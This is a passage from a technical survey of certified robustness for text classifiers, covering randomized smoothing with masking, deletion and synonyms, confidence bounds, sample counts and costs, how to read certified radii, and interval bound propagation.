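CluCERT's clustering added little to the reported radii. Without it, the average radius fell from 3.51 to 3.38 words on AG News and from 1.58 to 1.51 on SST-2. Self-denoising reached 3.08 and 1.38 in the same comparison, so most of CluCERT's lead over it comes from the synonyms.

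A defender can safely discard unreliable copies by judging each altered copy on its own and still dividing each label's votes by the total number of copies, including those discarded. Suppose 850 of 1,000 copies vote for the leading label and 150 for the other, and the filter rejects 50 votes for the leading label and 100 for the other. The shares are then 0.80 and 0.05, so the gap grows from 0.70 to 0.75. Dividing by the 850 remaining copies, as CluCERT does, would give a gap of 0.88, which the proof doesn't support.

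### Large language models without fine-tuning

CluCERT's base classifier was ChatGPT-3.5, which received only a written instruction and the altered text. Chen and colleagues also smoothed a safety detector based on GPT-4o, but only with light noise. Alpaca and ChatGPT-3.5 are several generations old, and newer models may handle heavily masked text much better. A defender can check this with little effort by measuring their accuracy on single random copies.

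When a language model's reply is not one of the labels, the defender needs a fixed rule for counting it. Counting it as a vote for no label is safe as long as the copy stays in the total. Leaving such copies out would cause the same problem as CluCERT's filter.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) tunes a language model on altered requests, then has it classify copies of a request that keep only k tokens. With a small k, a copy is more likely to contain none of the attacker's tokens but is harder to classify, so the defender tries several values on validation data and keeps the best. The method first divides the request into structural and semantic tokens, and its radius counts only edits to the semantic ones. The certificate holds only if an attacker cannot change which group a token belongs to.

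## Drawing the samples and counting their cost

Labelling every possible copy of a text gives the exact class share, but this is practical only for very short texts. A 19-word sentence with 80% of its words masked has 3,876 possible copies, fewer than the 6,000 random copies that Zeng and colleagues draw for each text. A 38-word news item with four visible words has 73,815, so sampling takes fewer runs of the base classifier. For long texts, sampling is the only option.

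### Turning votes into a lower bound

Suppose m of n random copies get the winning label. The proportion m/n may be above the true share by chance, so the defender replaces it with a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true share with probability at most α, the error rate.

The standard lower bound on the true share is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which Zeng and colleagues use. If the true share were below this bound, the probability of getting m or more votes out of n would be less than α. The bound is the α-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1, which reduces to α^(1/n) if all n copies agree. With 5,000 unanimous votes and an error rate α of 5%, the bound is 0.9994.

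For SAFER, Ye and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but ignores how one-sided the vote is. With K labels, they subtract

2 × √( (ln(1/α) + ln K) / (2n) )

from the gap between the two largest shares. With 5,000 copies, an error rate of 1% and two labels, this takes 0.046 off the gap, or 0.023 off the leading share. The table compares the two bounds at these settings.

| Copies voting for the label | Hoeffding bound | Clopper-Pearson bound |
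|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.577 | 0.584 |
| 90% | 0.877 | 0.890 |
| 95% | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| 100% | 0.977 | 0.999 |

The difference is largest for unanimous votes, where Hoeffding's inequality can certify several fewer edits than the Clopper-Pearson bound. With random deletion at a rate of 99%, 5,000 unanimous votes certify 68 edits with the Clopper-Pearson bound and 64 with Hoeffding's inequality. At a rate of 90%, both certify the maximum of six. Since the Clopper-Pearson bound takes one line of code in any statistics package, there is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a single share.

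### Picking the label, then certifying it

The defender also has to find out which label is winning. The usual procedure, which *Double Down on Defense* (2026) also uses to certify a system that matches images by digital fingerprints, takes two separate samples:

1. Draw a first sample of copies and pick the most frequent label.
2. Draw a larger, fresh sample and count the votes for that label only.
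3. Compute the lower bound on its share from the fresh sample.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the label with the largest radius whose threshold the bound exceeds.

Using the same sample to pick the label and to test it would raise the error rate. If two labels have equal shares, the defender would test whichever one led by chance in that sample, which can double the risk of a false certificate. A fresh sample avoids this because the label is fixed before the counting starts. Even if the first step picks the wrong label, a label with a true share below one half passes the last step with probability at most α.

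Published versions differ in the last step. Zeng and colleagues' procedure compares the picked label with the correct one and stops if they differ, so it works only on test texts with known labels. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues never abstain. They keep the first sample's label and report a radius of zero when the two samples disagree.

Both groups use 1,000 copies for the first sample. For the second, Zeng and colleagues use 5,000 and Huang and colleagues use 4,000. The first sample could be much smaller. If the leading label has a share of 0.80, a sample of 100 copies picks the wrong label less than once in ten million tries. At a share of 0.60, it picks the wrong label about 3% of the time, but such a text would have a radius of at most one word.

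### How many copies a certificate needs

The number of copies needed depends mainly on how close the true share is to the threshold for the desired radius. For a 43-word text with four words visible in each copy, certifying a radius of three replaced words requires a share above 0.759. The table shows roughly how many copies give a 95% chance of certifying that radius at an error rate of 5%.

| True class share | Copies needed |
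|---|---|
| 0.85 | 200 |
| 0.80 | 1,100 |
| 0.78 | 4,500 |
| 0.77 | 17,500 |
| 0.765 | 64,000 |
| 0.761 | 830,000 |

A text half as far from the threshold needs about four times as many copies. A sample of 5,000 is far more than most texts need, but no practical sample is large enough for the few that are very close to a threshold.

The bound improves faster with more copies when the votes are nearly unanimous. At an error rate of 5%, n unanimous votes give a lower bound of about 1 − 3/n on the share, so ten times as many copies bring the bound ten times closer to 1. With a 30,000-word vocabulary, uniform replacement overtakes masking at a share of 0.999993, and proving that share would still take about 430,000 copies, all with the same vote.

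A stricter error rate requires few extra copies by comparison. Lowering the rate from 5% to 0.1% takes about 2.3 times as many unanimous copies to prove the same share.

### What the error rate covers

The error rate applies to each text separately. If a defender certifies 1,000 test texts at 5%, up to 50 certificates may be false on average, and the certified accuracy may be up to five percentage points too high. The actual number should be much smaller, because an overestimated share makes a certificate false only if it crosses a threshold.

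To be 95% confident in all 1,000 certificates at once, the defender can divide the error rate by 1,000. With 5,000 copies, this lowers the bounds only slightly, from 0.9994 to 0.9980 for a unanimous vote and from 0.893 to 0.883 for a 90% vote. None of the text papers discussed here reports such a correction.

A system that answers queries has a harder problem, since an attacker can submit the same text repeatedly until an unlucky sample produces a false certificate. If each attempt carries the full 5% risk, at least one of one hundred attempts would succeed with a probability of over 99%. One remedy is to give the k-th query an error rate of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These rates add up to 5% over an unlimited number of queries, provided that each query gets new random copies. At the millionth query, 5,000 unanimous votes would still prove a share of at least 0.9939, which is enough to certify the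 maximum of six edits at a 90% deletion rate.

### The certified classifier and the one in use

The certificate applies to the exact smoothed classifier, but a deployed system approximates that classifier by voting over a random sample of edited texts, so it can return the wrong label even when the certificate is correct.

In the 43-word text with a share of 0.80 and a certified radius of three words, an attacker who replaces three words can reduce the share to 0.54 in the worst case. The correct label still has the majority, so the certificate holds. But a vote of 100 copies would be wrong about 21% of the time, and an attacker who submits the text ten times would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. With 1,000 copies, a single vote would be wrong about 0.5% of the time.

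Cohen and colleagues deal with this by letting the classifier abstain when the vote is too close. At an error rate of 5%, the winner of a two-label vote over 100 copies needs at least 61 votes. On the attacked text above, the system would return the wrong label about 0.2% of the time, but it would abstain about 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues' prediction procedure always returns the leading label, however close the vote.

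Zeng et al. and Huang et al. both use 100 copies per prediction when they run attack programs. The accuracies they report under attack are therefore for the 100-copy vote, which may be easier to fool than the exact smoothed classifier. An attack program counts the first wrong label as a success, even if a second vote on the same text would have been correct. But the random changes between votes can mislead the program's search, so the net effect is hard to predict.

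### Measured running times

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues measured how long one A100 graphics processor takes to certify a text with RoBERTa at a masking or deletion rate of 90%. The times cover 5,000 copies, including the first sample.

| Dataset | Average words | Masking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 3,969 ms | 2,367 ms |
| IMDB | 231 | 13,331 ms | 3,311 ms |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 13,899 ms | 3,319 ms |
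| LUN | 270 | 14,641 ms | 4,819 ms |
| SatNews | 385 | 17,767 ms | 5,778 ms |

Deletion is faster than masking here, as in training, because the network has less text to process. A copy of a 385-word article has about 38 words after deletion, while a masked copy keeps its full length. The text shrinks by a factor of ten but the time falls only by a factor of three, presumably because preparing the copies and moving them to the processor also takes time. On AG News, where even the masked copies are short, deletion reduces the time by only 40%. Masking could get most of the same saving if the defender removed the mask symbols before classification, as self-denoising does at high masking rates.

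Huang and colleagues estimate that certification took 250 GPU-hours. Multiplying the times in the table by the sizes of the test sets gives a total of about 222 hours, so the estimate can hardly include all the other masking and deletion rates they tested. Running the attack programs took far longer, an estimated 200 GPU-days, even with only 100 copies per prediction. On IMDB, for example, TextFooler took an average of 12 seconds per review against the undefended classifier, 173 with deletion and 302 with masking.

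Adapting the deletion rate to the length of the text saves some more time. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues report that certifying an IMDB review takes 2,896 ms with AdaptDel and 1,812 ms with AdaptDel+. Searching for the radius is more complicated than with a fixed rate but takes up less than 5% of that time. Calibrating AdaptDel+ on IMDB took 12 hours, and the faster certification saves that much time after about 29,000 reviews.

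The reported timings for SpamAssassin conflict. AdaptDel was 20% faster than fixed-rate deletion in a separate benchmark, but slower in the table of average times, at 4,090 ms against 3,319 ms. It is therefore unclear whether AdaptDel is faster than a fixed rate on texts of this length.

### Paying by the token

Companies that offer language models over the internet charge by the token. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the table uses a round $1 per million input tokens, which readers can scale to the model they use. The other assumptions are 1.3 tokens per word or mask symbol, a 50-token instruction with every copy, and a rate of 90% for both kinds of noise. The table leaves out the cost of the answer, which can be a single token.

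| Text | One ordinary classification | Vote of 100 copies, deletion | Certificate from 5,000 copies, deletion | Certificate from 5,000 copies, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News item | $0.0001 | $0.006 | $0.28 | $0.50 |
| SatNews article | $0.0006 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $2.75 |

Certifying all 7,202 SatNews test articles would cost about $3,600 with deletion and $19,800 with masking. Much of the deletion cost comes from repeating the instruction, which makes up 50 of the roughly 55 tokens in each copy of an AG News item. A shorter instruction or a discount for repeated input would therefore reduce the bill considerably. A model that reasons in writing before answering would be much more expensive, because it would write out its reasoning 5,000 times.

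### Stopping early

Methods for text have so far reduced computation mostly by reducing the work per copy. AdaptDel uses shorter copies, and CluCERT uses word lists in place of a language model. Methods that draw fewer copies come from work on images, where the need is greater. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) puts the usual number at 10,000 to 100,000 per image. Most of the image methods use only the votes, so they should work for text without any change to the proof.

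Checking the Clopper-Pearson bound after every vote and stopping once it is high enough raises the overall chance of an error, because each check is another chance for one. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) allows a few checks at sample sizes fixed in advance and divides the error rate equally among them. At each check, the method certifies the desired radius, gives up if success looks unlikely, or draws a much larger fresh sample.

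*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, series of intervals that all contain the true share at once with probability 1 − α. In the simpler of two versions, the defender updates the interval after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on copies, allotting α/(k(k + 1)) of the error rate to the k-th update. In the other version, a hypothetical gambler bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if the share had a particular value. The defender can rule out that value if the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1/α.

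Voráček tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by using them to decide whether an image has a given certified radius. The betting version needed an average of 531 copies for a radius of 0.5 and 2,130 for a radius of 2, while Horváth and colleagues' method needed 1,976 and 4,623. The usual fixed sample is 100,000 copies.

The savings for text could be similarly large. If all copies of the 43-word text agree, Voráček's simpler version certifies three replaced words after 32 copies and the maximum of six after 256, at an error rate of 5%. A certified radius is a whole number of words, so the defender does not need a precise share and can stop sampling as soon as the interval lies between two neighbouring thresholds. If a text's share is very close to a threshold, the defender would still need to cap the number of copies and accept the smaller radius once the cap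 is reached.

Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson bound by adding a random number to the calculation, which makes the error rate exactly α instead of at most α. The gain is greatest for shares close to 1. It matters more for Gaussian noise, whose radius grows without limit as the share approaches 1, than for word noise, whose radius has a maximum that a few hundred unanimous votes can often reach.

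### Replacing or reusing the samples

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) avoid sampling once the classifier is in use. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the class shares from the unaltered image in a single run. They measure how far its predictions exceed the Clopper-Pearson bounds on held-out images, and subtract a fixed margin based on this from every later prediction. Certified accuracy on four image datasets was within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy from sampling 10,000 noisy copies. Including the computation needed to prepare it, the surrogate used less than sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or after about 200,000 when compared with a method that already stops early.

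These results use an error rate of 25% for all methods, far above the usual 5% or less for text. The bigger problem for security is that the guarantee holds only on average over inputs from the same source as the held-out ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when the inputs change. An attacker could look for texts on which the surrogate is too confident. With sampling, the error rate holds for every text, including one an attacker has written. A surrogate therefore seems suitable for estimating certified accuracy on ordinary texts, but not for certifying a suspicious one.

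Reusing samples between models is safer. Voráček and Park et al. both mention work by Ugare et al. (2024), who transfer certificates from one network to a related one. If an updated base classifier disagrees with the old one on at most 1% of a text's random copies, the class's share of the votes can fall by at most 0.01. A defender who has stored random copies and their old labels can run the new model on 300 of them. If all the labels match, the disagreement is below 1% at 95% confidence. The old lower bound minus 0.01 is then valid for the new model, with the two error rates added. Renewing a certificate after a model update would take 300 runs per text instead of 5,000, as long as the update leaves nearly all the votes unchanged.

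## Reading a certified radius counted in edited words

"Certified to five words" can mean five swaps from a synonym list, five arbitrary replacements, or five edits that may include insertions and deletions, depending on the noise. The table shows how many edits some changes to "a truly great film" count as under each threat model, assuming "fine" is a listed synonym of "great".

| Edited text | Listed synonyms | Any replacement | Insertion and deletion too |
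|---|---|---|---|
| a truly fine film | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a truly gr8 film | not covered | 1 | 1 |
| not a truly great film | not covered | not covered | 1 |
| truly great film a | not covered | 4 | 2 |

If a text contains a change marked "not covered", the certificate does not apply to it, however large the radius. The radii that Text-CRS gives for inserted words are distances between embeddings, so they don't belong in a table of radii counted in edited words.

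### What counts as a word

The number of edits a change counts as also depends on the unit. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues include the tokenizer that splits a text into units in the threat model, and keep it separate from the classifier's own tokenizer. Their noise and attacker both edit words separated by white space, and RoBERTa then splits the remaining words into smaller pieces. They note that the same method can certify against edits to single characters instead.

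| Edit | Cost in white-space words | Cost in characters |
|---|---|---|
| "worthwhile" to "w0rthwhile" | 1 | 1 |
| "spend" to "expend" | 1 | 2 |
| "good" to "dreadful" | 1 | 7 |
| "worthwhile" to "worth while" | 2 | 1 |
| adding "not" | 1 | 4, with the space |

A radius of five characters covers five single-character misspellings, but it doesn't cover the change from "good" to "dreadful". Adding a space to "worthwhile" counts as two word edits, because "worth" replaces "worthwhile" and "while" is inserted. A deletion certificate for five words is therefore only sure to cover two misplaced spaces. A masking certificate doesn't cover the added space at all, because it makes the text one word longer.

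When edits are counted in subword tokens, the pieces of words that models such as RoBERTa take as input, the number of edits in a change depends on the model's vocabulary. A tokenizer might store "worthwhile" as one piece but split "w0rthwhile" into "w", "0", "r", "th" and "while". Changing that one character would count as five edits, a replacement and four insertions. White space doesn't mark word boundaries in Chinese, so splitting on it would count a whole sentence as one word.

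### The ceiling set by the noise

For long texts, masking and random deletion can both certify at most 3, 6 and 13 replaced words at rates of 80%, 90% and 95% respectively, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. Certifying r words requires the rate raised to the power r to exceed one half.

When the median radius equals the ceiling, it mostly reflects the noise level. The deletion results of Huang and colleagues on SpamAssassin show where the classifier, rather than the noise, starts to limit the radius. Because spam filtering has only two labels, one can also work backwards from the median radius to the lower confidence bound on the median e-mail's class share.

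| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Median radius | Class share of the median e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | above 0.90 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | above 0.80 |
| 80% | 3 | 3 | above 0.988 |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | above 0.969 |
| 95% | 13 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| 99% | 68 | 25 | 0.72 to 0.73 |

At rates up to 90%, more than half of the e-mails reach the ceiling, so a better classifier could not have raised the median. At 95%, the median is 10 words with deletion and 11 with masking. Both are below the ceiling of 13, so these medians depend partly on the classifiers. The medians at the lowest rates are also uninformative about the task, because they are 0, 1 and 1 at deletion rates of 50%, 60% and 70% on all five datasets, which range from film reviews to satirical news.

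For short texts, masking has a slightly lower ceiling because the number of visible words must be a whole number. At 80% masking, the rounding rule of Zeng and colleagues leaves eight words of a 38-word news item visible. Replacing three words then affects 52% of the copies, so the ceiling is two words. Huang and colleagues report the same number as the median for AG News at that rate. At 90% masking, the ceiling for a 38-word item is five words.

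### Summarizing a whole test set

The most informative summary is a curve of certified accuracy at every radius. Huang and colleagues warn in *AdaptDel* that reducing this curve to a single number loses important information. Most papers still report one number in their tables, and each of the usual choices can mislead.

**The median radius** has to count misclassified texts as failures. Zeng and colleagues give the example of five texts, two misclassified and three with radii of 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1, but it would be 2 if the errors were left out, and misclassifying the least certain texts could then raise a classifier's median. The median also doesn't show how the radii are distributed, so a classifier that certifies 51% of texts to three words and mislabels the rest has the same median as one that certifies every text to three words.

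A more serious problem with the **mean radius** is that a classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large one, given enough random copies. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove this for images with Gaussian noise in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. The mean also rises far more with progress on easy images than on hard ones. Raising a class share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the mean as raising another from 0 to 0.76. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the training methods with higher means had lower class shares on hard images than plain training with noise.

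Word noise puts a ceiling on the certified radius, so the mean radius can't grow without limit, but a classifier that ignores the text can still have a higher mean than a useful one. With a deletion rate of 90%, a classifier that labels every IMDB test review positive would certify the half that are positive to six words and get the other half wrong, for a mean radius of 3.0. CERT-ED at the same rate has an accuracy of 88% but a mean radius of only 2.35, and AdaptDel reaches only 2.86.

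The certified accuracy curve reveals the trick, because at radius zero the constant program scores 50% and CERT-ED scores 88%. The curve also shows that the larger radii on IMDB mean little. CERT-ED's median radius there is two words, so it certifies no more than half of the reviews to three words, and from that radius upwards the constant program does at least as well. Readers should therefore always compare certified accuracy with the proportion of test texts with the most common label.

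Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of class shares instead of a mean radius. For text, this would also preserve differences that are lost when the radius is rounded to whole words. At a deletion rate of 80%, for example, a two-label classifier gets a radius of two words whether its class share is 0.87 or 0.98.

Expressing the radius as a share of text length makes short and long texts easier to compare. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 11.4% of the words for AG News at 90% masking and 10% for SST-2 at 80% masking. By this measure the two datasets look almost equally robust, although the reported radii are five words for AG News and two for SST-2. Correcting the counting error in those radii takes one word off each, which lowers the share to roughly 9% for AG News and roughly 5% for SST-2.

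Percentages also show how small most certificates are compared with real attacks. Six words are 16% of a 38-word news item but 1.6% of a 385-word article. Li and colleagues' attacks on AG News could change up to 30% of the words, or about 11 in an average item, which is twice the ceiling on the certified radius at 90% masking.

If an attacker replaces a tenth of the words in a long text and each copy has six visible words, the proportion of copies with no visible replaced word is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With seven visible words, it falls below half, to 48%. The ceiling therefore allows at most six visible words per copy if the classifier must withstand changes to a tenth of the words, whether the text has 200 words or 2,000.

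### Counting the texts inside the radius

A masking certificate for four words and a deletion certificate for three are hard to rank, because each covers edits that the other doesn't. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the certified cardinality, the number of different texts within the radius. For replacements in a text of n words, with a vocabulary of V words and a radius of r, it is

Σ C(n, i) × (V − 1)ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r.

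Take a 38-word news item, RoBERTa's vocabulary of 50,265 entries and a radius of two:

1. The attacker can choose two of the 38 positions in 703 ways.
2. Each of the two words has 50,264 possible replacements, which gives about 2.53 × 10⁹ combinations for each pair of positions.
3. The product is about 1.78 × 10¹². The texts with one replaced word or none add only about two million.

The total is 10^12.25 texts, the figure that Huang and colleagues report for AG News at 80% masking. With deletion at the same rate and the same median radius, they report at least 10^12.65, or 2.5 times as many. Allowing insertions and deletions is a major change to the threat model, but it increases the count far less than adding one word to the radius does. In the example, going from two replaced words to three multiplies the number of texts by about 600,000.

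*AdaptDel* reports an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the median cardinality of the certified region. On SpamAssassin, the median rose from 10^38.66 with CERT-ED to 10^72.74 with AdaptDel+. In CERT-ED's own results, the median cardinality is 10^38.66 at a median radius of six words and 10^67.04 at ten, or about seven orders of magnitude per word. The 34 orders gained by AdaptDel+ therefore correspond to a radius about five words larger for the median e-mail.

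The count also depends on an arbitrary choice of vocabulary. Huang and colleagues state that vocabulary size is part of the threat model, and they use RoBERTa's vocabulary, which includes pieces of words. But under their certificate, an attacker can write any string of characters between two spaces. Counting all strings of ten lower-case letters as possible replacements would raise the number of texts covered by the example's two-word certificate from 10^12.25 to about 10³¹, without changing what an attacker can do.

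Almost all of these texts are nonsense. If every word in the news item had ten replacements that made sense in context, about 70,000 of the 1.78 × 10¹² texts, or one in 25 million, would use only those replacements. The rest can still do harm, since a spammer may be happy to send garbled text if it gets through the filter. But protecting against all of them requires heavy noise and lowers accuracy. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues concede that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

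### Edits that ought to change the label

Some texts within the radius make sense and deserve a different label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, use the sentence "the movie was good", which becomes a complaint when "not" is inserted. If a smoothed classifier labels the original positive with a certified radius of one edit of any kind, the certificate proves that it also labels "the movie was not good" positive, which is an error.

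Researchers usually define an adversarial example to exclude such cases. Zeng and colleagues also exclude texts whose label human annotators are unsure about, but their proof doesn't use this condition. The alternative is to restrict the attacker's choices. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues choose the permitted replacements for each word so that the edited text will probably be grammatical and keep its label. Even a carefully chosen replacement can change the meaning, because a word's synonyms depend on its context. "Competition" can replace "race" in a report on athletics but not in "the whole race of human kind".

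Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, argue that a classifier also fails when it keeps its label after an edit changes the text's meaning. They call an edited text a fickle example if the classifier's label changes but the true label doesn't, and an obstinate example if the true label changes but the classifier's label doesn't. In one of their tasks, recognising duplicate questions, BERT correctly labelled "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and a reworded version as duplicates. When they replaced "difference" with "sameness", BERT still labelled the two questions as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

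They then tested whether defending against fickle examples makes obstinate ones more common. They trained RoBERTa, with and without SAFER's random synonyms, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked it by substituting synonyms and by substituting single antonyms. The third row shows their own method, which also trains the network to separate a text from its antonym version.

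| Training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER's random synonyms | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced adversarial training | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER's training made the network much more resistant to synonym substitutions but more prone to obstinate errors, in which it keeps its prediction even though an antonym has changed the true label. BERT showed the same pattern. The success rates for antonym attacks are probably somewhat too high because, as Chen, Ji and Evans acknowledge, an antonym doesn't always change the true label. Their method reduces obstinate errors but loses most of SAFER's protection against synonyms, and it has no certificate.

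The antonyms in this experiment lie outside SAFER's guarantee, so the extra errors are a side effect of training. In masking and deletion certificates, antonyms lie inside the radius, so the errors follow directly from the proof, and a larger radius guarantees more errors on such texts. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), Gardner and colleagues argue for testing classifiers on minimal edits that change the true label, because these edits show where the correct boundary between labels is. A constant classifier would have the largest possible radius, but it would mislabel the edited text whenever it had labeled the original correctly.

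Many filters should keep the same label after a small edit. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, whereas fake news detection usually relies on features of the whole text. A 228-word advertisement for fake medicine remains spam if the sender rewrites six words. Nearly every edit within the radius preserves the true label of such a text, so the defender wants the classifier's label to stay the same too.

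This reply is convincing for the label that an attacker wants to escape, but much less so for the other label. A link counts as a single white-space word. If a filter certifies a legitimate e-mail as legitimate to a radius of six edits of any kind, it provably lets the same e-mail through after someone adds a link to a phishing page. One inserted "not" can also turn an accurate news report into a false one. An evaluation of a spam filter should therefore report the radii for the two labels separately, because a large radius is a strength for spam and may be a weakness for legitimate mail. Lowering the voting threshold for the dangerous label, as Huang and colleagues tried for malware, increases the radii for that label and reduces them for the other.

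Adding one "not" to a 231-word film review reverses a single statement, but the review as a whole may still be favourable. A radius of two words is therefore less absurd for IMDB reviews than for a four-word sentence.

### Paraphrases outside the radius

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also object that robustness to word replacement does not measure robustness to rewording. A classifier may be robust for "the movie was good" and every version with one or two synonyms, such as "the film was nice", and still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller", which shares no words with the original and is therefore at edit distance four from it.

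A larger radius cannot solve this problem. Four edits are enough to turn a four-word text into any other text of up to four words, so a classifier with a certified radius of four on that text must give all of them the same label, including "the movie was terrible". In general, a certificate that covers every complete rewording of an n-word text at the same length also covers every other text of that length. Chen, Ji and Evans describe the difficulty as a misalignment between distance and meaning: a text with a different true label can be closer to the original than one with the same label. For example, "the movie was not good" is one edit from the original, while the paraphrase is four edits away.

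Synonym certificates avoid part of the difficulty, since SAFER can cover a change to every word of a text. But each word can only be replaced by one from its synonym list, and the order must stay the same, so "an enjoyable thriller" is still not covered. Huang and colleagues mention attacks that have a language model paraphrase whole sentences. These attacks take little effort, and a certificate for six words covers them only if the paraphrase stays within six edits.

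La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose measuring "semantic robustness" instead. One chooses a linguistic rule, such as negation, uses it to generate new texts, and labels each as a competent reader would. The classifier is robust to the rule if its accuracy on these texts is at most a small margin below its usual accuracy. The rule may add, remove or replace any number of words, and the correct label may change. The result is an average over test texts, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who searches for the worst one. But it can reveal both kinds of failure that a certified radius hides, misclassified paraphrases and ignored negations.

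## Choosing between randomized and deterministic certification

Randomized smoothing certifies the base classifier's majority vote over randomly edited copies of a text. This takes thousands of runs of the classifier per text and leaves a small chance that the certificate is false. Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies a single network without sampling. It calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every permitted edit. But the calculation has to follow the network layer by layer, and so far it gives useful results only for small networks trained for this kind of certification.

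### Pushing a box through a network

Suppose a network represents each word by two numbers, x and y, and labels a text "positive" when its final score is above zero. An attacker may replace "good" with "fine" or "nice". Interval bound propagation (IBP) draws the smallest box that contains all three words, then computes lower and upper bounds on each later number in the network.

| Value | good | fine | nice | IBP range |
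|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| y | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| a = x + y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| b = x − y, or 0 if negative | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 |
| c = a + b | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| d = a − b | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| score = c + d − 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

All three words give a score of 1.0, so no swap can change the label, but the proof fails because the IBP range includes negative scores. The range is too wide partly because the box contains points that match no word, such as x = y = 0.6. IBP also treats the inputs of each layer as independent. The lowest c requires b = 0 and the lowest d requires b = 0.4, yet IBP combines the two in its lower bound on the score.

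The range widens from 0.4 at the start to 2.4 at the end. A shallower network that computed the score directly as 2a − 2.2 would leave every word's score unchanged, and IBP would certify it, with a range from 0.2 to 1.8.

For a layer with weights W and constants v, the output range is centred at W(low + high)/2 + v and extends |W|(high − low)/2 to either side. Certifying a text therefore takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, no matter how many synonyms the attacker can combine.

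### Training against the bound

Two groups applied IBP to text classifiers in 2019. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word with one of up to eight neighbours, which gives the median IMDB review about 10³¹ permitted versions. They train the network to minimize

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss,

where κ sets the weight of robustness. The worst-case loss takes the least favourable value in the network's output range. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, a small convolutional network gave these results.

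| Training | Accuracy under a genetic search attack | Certified accuracy with IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random synonyms | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Against the IBP bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

After training against the bound, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by only 0.8 percentage points, so the bound is nearly exact for this network and these texts. Training can't tighten a smoothing certificate in the same way, because it can raise the class share but can't reduce the loss.

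The training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network fitted even its training data poorly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues start training with a shrunken box and grow it to full size. Without this step, certified accuracy fell by 5 points. They also pass each word's vector through a trainable layer before drawing the box. Without that layer, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% on the development set.

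In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) limit the number of swaps. They take all texts with a single swap, scale their differences from the original by the permitted number of swaps, and bound the first layer's outputs over the resulting shape. A box around every word's synonyms would also cover texts in which all words change at once. If ten words each contribute to a sum and one swap can change it by at most 0.1, the box allows a change of 1.0, while the scaled shape for three swaps allows 0.3.

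They checked their networks by trying every permitted text. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then the proportion of texts that the network labels correctly under every permitted edit. (SST is the collection of film-review sentences on which SST-2 is based.)

| Training | SST, 3 synonyms | SST, 3 typos | AG News, 2 typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8%, 69.8% | 79.8%, 10.3% | 89.5%, 65.1% |
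| On attacked texts | 85.0%, 74.6% | 79.0%, 25.8% | 90.5%, 81.6% |
| Against the IBP bound | 81.7%, 76.5% | 74.2%, 73.1% | 87.6%, 87.1% |

For three synonyms, IBP training gained 1.9 points over training on attacked texts but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.3 points, a loss that outweighs the gain for many uses. For three typos in a sentence, it gained 47 points. The permitted typos replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, so the texts keep their length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues provide a deterministic certificate for character edits that can also change the length, within a limited Levenshtein distance.

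The exhaustive check is a deterministic certificate that is easy to overlook for short texts. With the synonyms in this experiment, no SST sentence had more than 5,136 versions within three swaps, and labelling all of them takes about as many classifier runs as a typical smoothing certificate. The result is exact, applies to the unmodified classifier, and requires no access to its weights. However, the check quickly becomes impractical, since two typos in an AG News item allow up to 260,282 versions.

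### Tighter bounds for transformers

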